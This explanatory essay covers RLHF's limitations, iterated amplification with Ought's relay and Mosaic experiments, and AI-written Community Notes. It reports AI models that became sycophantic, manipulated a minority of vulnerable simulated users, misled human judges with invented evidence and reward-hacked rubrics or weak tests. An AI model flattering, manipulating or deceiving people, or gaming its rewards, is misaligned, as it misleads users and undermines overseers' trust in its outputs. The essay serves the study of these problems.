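*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls a single reward function for a diverse society "fundamentally misspecified", because the usual formula treats differences between people as noise. The survey cites a proof that yes-or-no preferences cannot reveal a mixture of different reward functions without additional context, so collecting more of the same data won't necessarily help. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) argues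 that pooling ratings is already a kind of election whose voting rule nobody chose openly.

Some replies change the model of the rater. Developers can score each rater on how consistently they choose the higher-reward answer, much as Dawid and Skene's method estimates each worker's reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a single fixed score per rater is crude. A lawyer who rates contracts carefully may rate poems at random. The score also measures noise, so it doesn't help when two careful raters want different things.

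Another response is to fit a separate reward model for each group of raters. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) found that such models predicted each group's choices better, though the work was preliminary and did not test the answers of a language model trained on them. Each group can also have its own language model, but if everyone has to share one, somebody must decide how to combine the rewards. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes raising the reward of whichever group is worst off, which favours a compromise that every group can accept over an answer that delights only the majority.

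*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, 2024) considers both personalization and aggregation. If raters can state how strongly they prefer an answer, some will exaggerate to sway the result, as voters might in an election. Park designs a rule to deal with untruthful raters. Asking raters only to choose between A and B leaves less room for exaggeration, but it doesn't record how strongly honest raters prefer their choice.

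Disagreement can also mean that both answers are acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) asks what a pooled preference measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. A 60–40 split over two good birthday poems shouldn't teach a model that one of them is wrong, yet the formula treats it the same as a 60–40 split over a political question. Separate rewards for groups would be a poor remedy here. Asking raters whether each answer is acceptable, as well as which one they prefer, would be more useful.

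### How raters' mistakes become rewards

A reward model that predicts raters perfectly will also predict their mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's raters to reward humility about uncertain facts, and they suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

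Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. Models trained on their choices can become sycophantic, meaning that they endorse a user's beliefs even when those beliefs are false. Suppose that before training, a model corrects a certain mistake 80% of the time and agrees with it 20% of the time. If agreeing gets 1 point more reward than correcting, the formula for the end of training gives an agreement rate of 40% when β is 1 and 83% when β is 3. The rate rises less if the model is very likely to correct the mistake before training. If it initially agreed only 1% of the time, it would agree less than 3% of the time after training with β = 1.

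Shapira and colleagues looked for such reward gaps in publicly available reward models. For each question, they added a hint of the user's wrong belief, generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and compared the average scores. The endorsing answers scored higher on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They then had a language model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the rest. The selection method was the same in both cases, so the increase in sycophancy came from errors in the reward.

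Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater might favour agreement because an agreeable answer can feel kinder or because the rater shares the user's mistake. If the second reason matters much, this bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. The researchers leave this as a conjecture, but chatbot users rate answers to their own prompts whenever they press the thumbs-up button.

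In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that was trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI believed that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, the effect of the ratings can't be separated from that of the other changes.

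Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automatic tests looked good, none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and released the model. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users liked the answers, and so did the new reward. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later promised to let doubts like the testers' block a release even when the metrics look good.

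Users may not notice when agreement is bad for them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict and repair it. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic model's responses as better, trusted it more, and were more likely to want to use it again, according to the 2025 version of the paper. Training on their ratings would therefore have rewarded sycophancy.

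An average rating can also hide harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one test, only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, and the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Vulnerable users might be harder to identify among real people, but a developer who tested such a model only on the other users would see nothing wrong.

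### Persuasive but wrong

Flattery works because raters like it, but a model could also earn undeserved rewards by making errors that raters can't find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people to judge a model's answers to questions about long stories. The model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice, and the judges had three minutes to decide whether it was right. After RLHF, the judges approved its answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often, although its accuracy had barely changed. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. Some of the model's arguments relied on invented evidence.

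Even before RLHF, the judges were wrong at least 40% of the time on questions where guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original paper's code. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward a convincing argument but couldn't check it. The language model received only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough to answer the question, so it had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

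Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the experiment with the full stories and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut most of the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the part with human judges or rerun the second experiment, in which students judged computer programs. The students' approval rate was 14 percentage points higher after RLHF, but that experiment had a milder version of the same fault, which cut short about a third of the programming problems.

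The original percentages are therefore poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does, but they show what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model has the evidence needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and consider it a plausible risk for future models. The risk should grow as tasks get harder for raters to check, which is one reason to give raters AI help.

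### What people do in training in 2026

One way to avoid misleading human raters is to replace them, for example by rewarding code that passes automatic tests. But people still have to write the tests, and weak tests can also reward incorrect code. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward for passing was based on only the two simplest tests for each problem, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were still wrong.

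Few other jobs have an automatic test. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes AI companies' efforts to create such tests. The companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to define good work in their fields. Mercor, a firm that recruits these professionals, says about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that such platforms offer specialists $100 an hour or more.

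The report follows a former content marketer it calls Katya. On one Mercor project, she and several hundred others wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers reviewed the result. This is much slower than picking the better of two answers, but a model can attempt the same task thousands of times and be scored each time without anyone reading its answers.

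*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning the list into a reward, which is a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. Suppose a guide for a financial summary gives 5 points for the correct profit figure, 3 for mentioning a pending lawsuit and 2 for staying under a page. A one-page summary with the right figure but no lawsuit gets 7 out of 10. The expert who set the weights has decided that the lawsuit matters more than the length, whereas a rater in ordinary RLHF would make that judgement again, and perhaps differently, for each pair of summaries.

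Another AI model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a small example with 402 prompts. Experts had prepared an average of about seven yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. Training on four fifths of the prompts required scoring about 12,800 answers. The AI judge cost roughly $12, or about a tenth of a cent per answer, while TurKit's programs had paid people about 1.2 cents for each much simpler answer. The average score of the model being trained rose from 0.77 to 0.83 over the first three passes through the prompts, then fell during the last two.

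A model can score higher without giving better answers if it learns to satisfy the wording of a scoring guide but not its purpose. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a way to reduce it in medical question answering. In its method, language models write the dimensions of the scoring guide and judge the answers, so people do none of the routine work.

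AI raters can also replace people in simple comparisons. In 2022 Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers using a list of written principles, and its choices are used to train the reward model. Shapira and colleagues think their results support such methods, because explicit rules need not reflect raters' preference for agreement. But AI raters have biases too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people comparing pairs of answers chose the more sycophantic one about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time. Those models are more than a year old and newer ones may do better, but developers can find out only by comparing them with people or with known answers.

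Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. According to OpenAI's 2025 account, training starts from ideal answers written by people or by existing models. The rewards then depend on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with OpenAI's written rules for its models, and on whether users like them. People write many of the tasks and scoring guides and try out new models before release.

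Some people still do work much like that of InstructGPT's raters. When Katya's first project ended, Mercor offered her another, in which she scored conversations between a chatbot and real users on how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate.

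## Iterated amplification and the relay programming experiment

RLHF works only if raters can tell which of two answers is better. They can compare two birthday poems, but comparing two designs for a city's transit system would take a team of specialists months, and nobody would see the effects of the choice for years. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the backflip experiment, proposed a way to train models on such questions. Each person would do only a short piece of thinking, and a very large number of these would be combined into a judgement that no single person could reach.

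The proposal assumes that factored cognition works, meaning that a problem can be solved by splitting it into small questions that people can answer without knowing the whole. Find-Fix-Verify also split up a job, but its designers chose the steps in advance. In factored cognition, the people who do the work must also decide how to split it.

### Humans consulting HCH

Imagine that a man called Hugh has a machine that answers questions exactly as he would if he had the same machine to help him. The machine is in effect a second Hugh, who can consult a third, and so on. Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) calls this recursive process HCH, an abbreviation that is itself recursive because it stands for "humans consulting HCH".

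Suppose Hugh wants to prove a theorem. He sees that it would follow from three smaller results, so he asks the machine to prove each of them. The copy of Hugh who receives one of these either proves it or splits it again. Once the pieces are small enough to prove directly, each copy returns its proof to the one who asked for it, and the first Hugh combines the three he receives. The process ends only if each copy asks smaller questions than the one it received, because passing the same question on unchanged would never produce a proof.

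Nobody can build HCH, because it needs unlimited copies of a person. Christiano offered it as a definition of a person's "enlightened judgment". He thought it was the best definition available but said it had plenty of problems.

The labor needed for a limited version with real people grows quickly. If each person asks five sub-questions, and the splitting continues through six levels below the first question, the process requires 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 answers. At ten minutes each, they take about 3,255 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. A seventh level would raise the total to about 16,300 hours.

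A reader asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had a day and could ask ten questions. He guessed it could go from no calculus to general relativity, but said this was hard to know and most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. The reader was unsure how optimistic to be, since one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

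### Replacing the tree with a model

Iterated amplification is a training method that aims to get the tree's answers without running the tree. Each round has four steps:

1. A person splits a question into sub-questions.
2. The current model answers the sub-questions.
3. The person combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. The developers train a new model to give that answer directly, and it becomes the current model for the next round.

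The first three steps are called amplification because a person working with several copies of the model can do more than the model alone. The fourth is distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the answers of a slower or larger process.

In the first round the model is useless, so it learns to imitate what the person can do alone. In the second, the person has helpers that can each do about what a person can do in ten minutes, and the new model learns to match the whole group. If the imitation were perfect, the model after seven rounds would be as good as the tree of 19,531 answers. With 1,000 short worked examples per round, people would have to produce 7,000 examples, which would take about 1,170 hours. That is roughly a third of the time needed to run the tree once, and the finished model could then answer any number of questions without people.

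DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved in a similar way. It searched through possible moves before choosing one, and a neural network learned to predict what the search would choose, which made the next search better. The rules of Go determine who won, but iterated amplification has no such outside check, so the goal is defined only by how the person splits questions and combines answers. In the transit example, the person decides how much a cheaper design matters compared with better service for a poor district, and the model has to learn these value judgements along with the facts.

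OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says the method assumes that a person can recognise the smaller parts of a task and do the smallest ones. For example, someone might divide the task of protecting a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. One of the smallest tasks would be to decide whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

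### Algorithms in place of people

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the loop on five small computing problems. In one, the model received a rule for reshuffling 64 items and had to find where an item would end up after many reshuffles. To find its place after 40 reshuffles, one can ask where it is after 20, then where an item in that place would be after 20 more. In another problem, the model had to find the length of the shortest route between two points in a network.

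The experiment used a hand-written program instead of people to split questions and combine the answers. A second model learned to imitate the program and then produced the training data, so the researchers rarely had to call the program itself. In the full method, the second model would imitate a person, who would then have fewer queries to answer.

The main model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, while ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

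The experiment showed that a model can keep improving while it learns from answers built from its own earlier answers. This could have failed, because mistakes can multiply from level to level. If an answer depends on five sub-answers, each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 77% of the time. One level higher, the figure falls to 28%. Training therefore has to make each level very reliable before the next one can work well.

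However, the tasks were favourable because each had a known way to break it into parts, and the simplest questions always received correct answers. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments provided no evidence about whether people can break interesting real-world problems into parts.

### Summarising books by parts

OpenAI later tried a related method with people. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The models could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so a program cut each book into passages for the model to summarise. The model then summarised groups of these summaries, and repeated this until one summary of the whole book remained.

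People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and these comparisons trained a reward model. At the higher levels, people read only the summaries from the level below. Wu and colleagues estimated that each example would have cost more than 50 times as much if they had read whole books.

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, which were too new to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5, and just over 5% scored 6, a score that some of the human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones.

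They often left out important details or missed the wider context. One version's summary of Barack Obama's memoir introduces a woman called Laura who has advanced breast cancer, and the next sentence is about US policy in the Middle East. A detail like this may be worth including in a summary of its passage, but someone who has read only that passage can't know whether it belongs in the summary of the book.

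The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single stage. An error in an early summary can pass into every summary built on it, and people checking a later summary won't notice the error because they compare that summary only with the earlier ones. More training on the later stages did not solve this. A model trained only on the first part of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it.

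The project showed that people can usefully train a model on a task without seeing all of it. It did not show whether people can divide a task into the right parts, because splitting a book into passages takes no judgement. In the transit example, deciding what to ask is much of the work.

### The relay experiment

Ought, a nonprofit research group, wanted to know whether people could do this splitting themselves. Between September and November 2018 it ran a programming relay. The first player received a puzzle and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. A second player, who had not seen the puzzle, took over for ten minutes, and so on. The relay ended when somebody found the correct answer.

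The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. A simple one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Ought expected a player working alone to need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

103 programmers volunteered. They worked for a total of 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four, or one for every 12 hours of work. The average puzzle received 72 minutes of work, which is within the range that Ought expected one person to need. But the programmers spread their time unevenly across the puzzles, and only 25 puzzles had chains of more than five people.

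Players spent much of their time catching up. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step. A few times, this player needed the full ten minutes just to read the puzzle and the notes. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a small job that a newcomer could do without understanding the rest. On a puzzle about prime numbers, one such job was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime.

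The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent almost seven hours on a puzzle about numbers that contain every digit and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. Their program recorded which digits a number had used. One line wrongly marked the first digit as unused, and this bug was still there when the last player finished. Each player's ten minutes were too short to understand the puzzle, the notes and the program before looking for a mistake.

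Other chains did better. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, three players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another puzzle, 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only one hundred-millionth, but the puzzle still counted as unsolved.

The organisers concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than ordinary work on problems like these. They said the experiment does not show that relay work is much less efficient, because they made no rigorous comparison with people working alone and most players took only a few turns. A practised team might have found better ways to divide the puzzles. Ought also noted that the players' skills varied widely and that some could not have solved the puzzles alone, so it is hard to tell which failures were caused by dividing the work.

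The relay was also quite unlike HCH. Work passed from one player to the next instead of branching, and every player could see the whole puzzle. Players could set each other self-contained questions but were not required to.

### The Mosaic experiments

Ought's Mosaic software did enforce the split. Each person saw one question and could either answer it or write sub-questions for other people, who did not see the original. Ought reported on seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 people each, including staff from OpenAI. Most sessions used reading questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, and usually gave people 90 seconds for each piece of work.

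A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and became more optimistic about giving people longer to think while limiting how much text they could receive and pass on, for instance to 400 characters.

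In a later experiment, Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then defended the claim with smaller claims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

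Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 claims. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. With the full argument, the best scoring rule accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and one of the 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. But Ought chose this rule after seeing the results, and two other rules were right 59% and 55% of the time. Always answering "false" would have been right 51% of the time. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

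Some errors came from the splitting itself. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations describing "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The full review made clear that the characters were older; for example, one had graduated from college. These clues were scattered through the text and hard to fit into a short quotation for the judges.

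### Whether hard thinking can be split

In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued, in a deliberately one-sided essay, that these failures were predictable. In Wentworth's view, anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people has seen how badly people split up intellectual work. For example, Wentworth expects a contract written by a business owner who knows what they want and a lawyer who knows the law to be worse than one written by an owner who is also a legal expert. Businesses have had strong reasons to solve problems like this for centuries, and still have no general solution.

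An engineer who shared these doubts described teams of ten people designing a complex device. The team members constantly had to explain things to each other, because the best way to fix a problem with a laser might be to change the software, or to find out that the customer needed something else. The engineer thought that 100 people with a tenth of the time each could not have replaced such a team, because nobody would have understood enough of the design.

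Some replies pointed out that copies of a model, unlike a company's employees, have no careers to protect, so they have no reason to hide mistakes or compete for credit. Wentworth answered that small startups whose staff wanted the same thing still had serious trouble coordinating. Another reply was that a company has to teach its procedures to every new employee, but developers can train a model in an elaborate procedure once and then copy the model. Wentworth accepted this, but thought that if the proposal depended on it, researchers should already be testing such procedures on people.

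The two sides also interpreted the relay differently. Wentworth took it as confirmation of his view. One person who replied had also predicted poor results before anyone played, but blamed the ten-minute limit and would have been much more optimistic about 30 minutes. If the time limit was the problem, the relay shows that pieces of thought can be too short, but not whether longer ones would work.

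Part of the disagreement is about how well splitting has to work. Wentworth argued that a safety method built on splitting must handle nearly every sub-question, because one part that nobody can split may spoil the whole answer. Christiano and colleagues required much less, arguing that if ten copies of the model together do even 10% better than one, their answer is worth training on, however inefficient the process. But the method needs a gain in every round, and it stops improving at the first round where a person with helpers does no better than the model alone.

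### Language models in the human role

Since 2025, researchers have tested decomposition with language models doing the small pieces. These tests are cheaper than the relay, and every worker has the same skills. They show how splitting a task affects a running system, but they omit the step in iterated amplification that trains a new model on the combined answers.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that makes a mistake in 1% of moves has only a 37% chance of getting through the first 100 without an error. Meyerson and colleagues asked for one move per model call. For each move, they collected answers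 until one was a set number of votes ahead of every other, discarding answers with warning signs such as the wrong format. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake, using relatively small models.

If votes are independent, each is right with probability p, and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the chance that the right answer gets k votes ahead first is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 99% accuracy, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, so the system would have only a 34% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The relay lacked this remedy of repeating each step. Its players inherited each other's code, and nobody independently redid the line with the bug. But voting works only if the right answer is the most common one at every step, and the researchers fixed in advance what counted as a step.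 They describe how best to split a task as a separate, open question.

Splitting a task also loses information whenever one worker writes a summary for the next. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this loss against the errors a model makes as its working text gets longer. They illustrate the trade-off with an agent that checks a ledger, using invented but plausible error rates. For 10 transactions, their formula gives a single agent an 84% chance of making no mistakes, and two agents handling five each an 85% chance. For 20 transactions, the single agent's chance falls to 57%, while a team of four has a 71% chance. For 100, the single agent almost certainly fails, and a team of 20 succeeds 16% of the time.

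Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of loss for a real model on a ledger task. They predicted that splitting would start to help at about 10 steps, and it helped in all their tests, which used 20, 50 and 100 steps. The split system's success rate was always within 9 percentage points of their prediction. They tried only one task and one model, and none of the tests was short enough to check the predicted turning point.

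Results on other tasks are mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents. The teams did up to 81% better on financial questions that split easily and up to 70% worse on planning tasks where each step depends on the last. *WybeCoder* (2026) had models write programs together with proofs that they were correct. Splitting the work into smaller goals helped Gemini 3 greatly, but Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did better without it. Newer models have since replaced all four, and splitting may affect them differently.

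Who designs the split also seems to matter. Anchan and Sen cite a study by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six systems that automatically organised teams of agents usually did worse than asking one model several times and taking the most common answer. On one task with a lot of text, the automatic systems failed, but a split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. This supports Christiano's idea that a person can add something by coordinating copies of a model, at least when that person is an expert who can study the whole task. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still lists as an open problem which tasks people can usefully split.

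### Whether the loop preserves the person's intentions

Christiano hoped the method would produce a final model that is capable and also tries to do what the person wants. The argument is that the first model only imitates the person, and each later model imitates the person working with helpers that already share the person's aims. If no round introduces a new aim, the last model should have the same aims as the first. None of the trials with people tested this.

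Distillation is a weak point in the argument. The new model learns to give the same answers as the group, but it need not reach them in the same way. Christiano and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because solving a problem as a whole can be much more efficient than solving it in pieces. But it also means a person can approve of every step in the training examples without knowing how the finished model works. Supporters have therefore suggested also inspecting the inside of the model and searching for questions on which it behaves badly.

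The tree could also go wrong before distillation. Wentworth imagined a person deep in the tree who ignores the question and replies that whoever is at the top urgently needs to know something else, followed by a gripping argument. Anyone who finds the argument convincing will pass it up. In a tree with thousands of people, many such arguments might appear, and the most persuasive would travel furthest whether or not they were true, even if everyone meant well. A limit of 400 characters per message would make such arguments harder to spread but would also keep out useful context, as the short quotations did in the film review experiment.

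The definition of HCH has a related problem. A reader of Christiano's essay imagined an answer that persuades everyone who reads it to repeat it. If every copy of Hugh gave that answer, each would be responding as Hugh would, so the definition would be satisfied. Christiano agreed that HCH may not have a unique solution if questions can form a loop, and that developers would have to rule out bad solutions by other means.

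Even without manipulation, a message can change as it moves through a system. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, passed texts along chains of AI models, as in the game of telephone. Texts that began with very different levels of certainty and emotion all drifted towards moderate confidence and a calm, analytical tone. In a tree of models, a firm warning from the bottom could therefore reach the person at the top as a mild concern.

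The person at the top can guard against some of these failures by refusing unusual questions and distrusting surprising answers. Christiano expected this caution to make the system less capable. He left open whether a careful person could get a system that is capable and also reflects their judgement.

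## Community Notes: AI writers judged by human raters

Iterated amplification is meant to extend the judgement of one careful person, but people on a social network disagree about what is true and whose judgement to trust. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, therefore selects corrections that people on opposing sides accept. Language models have been writing some of these corrections since September 2025, but only people can rate them.

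A note is a short text, usually with a link to a source, that appears under a post. For example, a note under a photograph of a flood might explain that the picture is ten years old and link to the original news story. The system started in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still Twitter. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reports that volunteers must have used X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. They begin by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Once enough of their ratings have matched the system's final verdicts, they may also write notes.

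During the pilot, X showed the notes with the most "helpful" ratings. Raters tended to favour notes by people who shared their politics, so a large or active group could get its notes shown. X replaced this rule with bridging, which scores a note by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree with each other.

### How bridging scores a note

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that the system fits to these numbers:

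predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's score + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Leniency is positive for a rater who likes most notes and negative for a harsh one. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are also positive or negative numbers, and their product raises the prediction when the signs match and lowers it when they differ. The note's score is the approval that the other terms can't explain.

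The program adjusts all these numbers together until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings, without any labels for which raters are on the left or the right. People who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that in practice the viewpoints follow politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

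Suppose the overall average and leniency add up to 0.2 for every rater, and there are two camps with viewpoints of 1 and −1. To keep the example simple, ratings can take any value from 0 to 1. Both camps rate note X 0.7. The first camp rates note Y 1.0 and the second rates it 0.2. The formula fits these ratings exactly:

- Note X, both camps: 0.7 = 0.2 + 0.5 + 0
- Note Y, first camp: 1.0 = 0.2 + 0.4 + (1 × 0.4)
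- Note Y, second camp: 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.4 + (−1 × 0.4)

If nine raters come from the first camp and one from the second, Y has a plain average of 0.92 and X has 0.7, so a simple vote would publish Y. But X has the higher note score, 0.5 against 0.4, because the formula attributes part of the first camp's high ratings of Y to that camp's viewpoint. Ten more raters from the first camp would raise Y's average further but leave its note score at 0.4.

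The score measures agreement across a political divide, not accuracy, so a note that repeats a mistake both camps share can score well. Each rater also has only one viewpoint number, so the formula treats a disagreement unrelated to the main divide, such as one between fans of two football clubs, as random.

### Why most notes never appear

To be published, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, along with some other conditions. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains why the first of these is harder to meet than it looks. The fitting procedure includes a penalty that pulls every note's score towards zero, as if each note started with about nine extra ratings that added nothing to its score. For a note with k ratings, the result is roughly

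final score = score without the penalty × k / (k + 9)

With ten ratings, note X gets 0.5 × 10/19, or 0.26, and stays hidden. It would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40, and note Y could never reach it. Even a note that everyone in the example rated 1.0 would need nine ratings. The penalty stops a few friends from publishing a note by themselves, but it also holds back good notes on posts that few raters see.

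A "somewhat helpful" rating can also push a note from just above the threshold to below it. One from a rater in the example contributes 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, which is less than 0.40.

X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had failed only the 0.40 threshold. A third of them would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from established raters after their first day.

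The delay matters because posts spread fast. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which notes cut reposts by nearly half once attached, but took 15 hours on average to appear. By then a post had typically reached 80% of its audience.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note as soon as its support in each camp is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 notes to those X published. When both rules published a note, the new rule did so a median of 0.9 hours sooner. Raters chosen at random found the added notes helpful 86% of the time, compared with 91% for everything X published. The rule would also be easier to abuse. Used alongside X's rule, it would let five established accounts working together publish 17.7% of the notes they targeted, up from 4.0%.

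More ratings don't help when the camps truly disagree, so a false claim is hardest to correct under bridging when one camp firmly believes it. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours over several cycles, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026). Influencers claimed that officials had rigged the vote count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this. People and AI systems both proposed notes, but none won enough support to appear.

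### Language models as note writers

X let outside developers build AI note writers in 2025 and admitted the first one on September 2. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, describes the rules. A new AI writer submits 50 test notes, which software checks for broken links, abuse and opinion. After that, human ratings determine how many notes it can submit each day. X subtracts the number of its rejected notes from the number of its helpful ones and divides by the total, which excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A result of 10% generally allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Raters see a label on every note that an AI system submits this way.

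The largest AI writer is X's own, called the Community Writer. It works in four main stages:

1. A small model predicts which posts could get a helpful note, using data such as the author's history and how many people have shared the post.
2. Two versions of Grok, the company's language model, research the post and draft notes. They may also decide that it doesn't need one.
3. Other models reject drafts that they expect raters to dislike. One of them compares each draft with 100 recent successes and 100 recent failures.
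4. After submission, a further model follows the ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

Over four weeks in June 2026, X's largest candidate feed contained 682,889 posts. The first model passed 116,649 of them. The Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 and submitted notes for 8,981, and raters found notes on 946 of these posts helpful. Volunteers therefore had to consider AI notes on only about one in 76 of the posts in the feed.

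This selection makes good use of the raters' time. In the same four weeks, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones while receiving 22% of the ratings. Human writers still covered posts that AI writers missed. Among posts with a helpful note, 30% had no note proposed by an AI system, and 42% had none proposed by a person. The number of helpful notes per day from all writers rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

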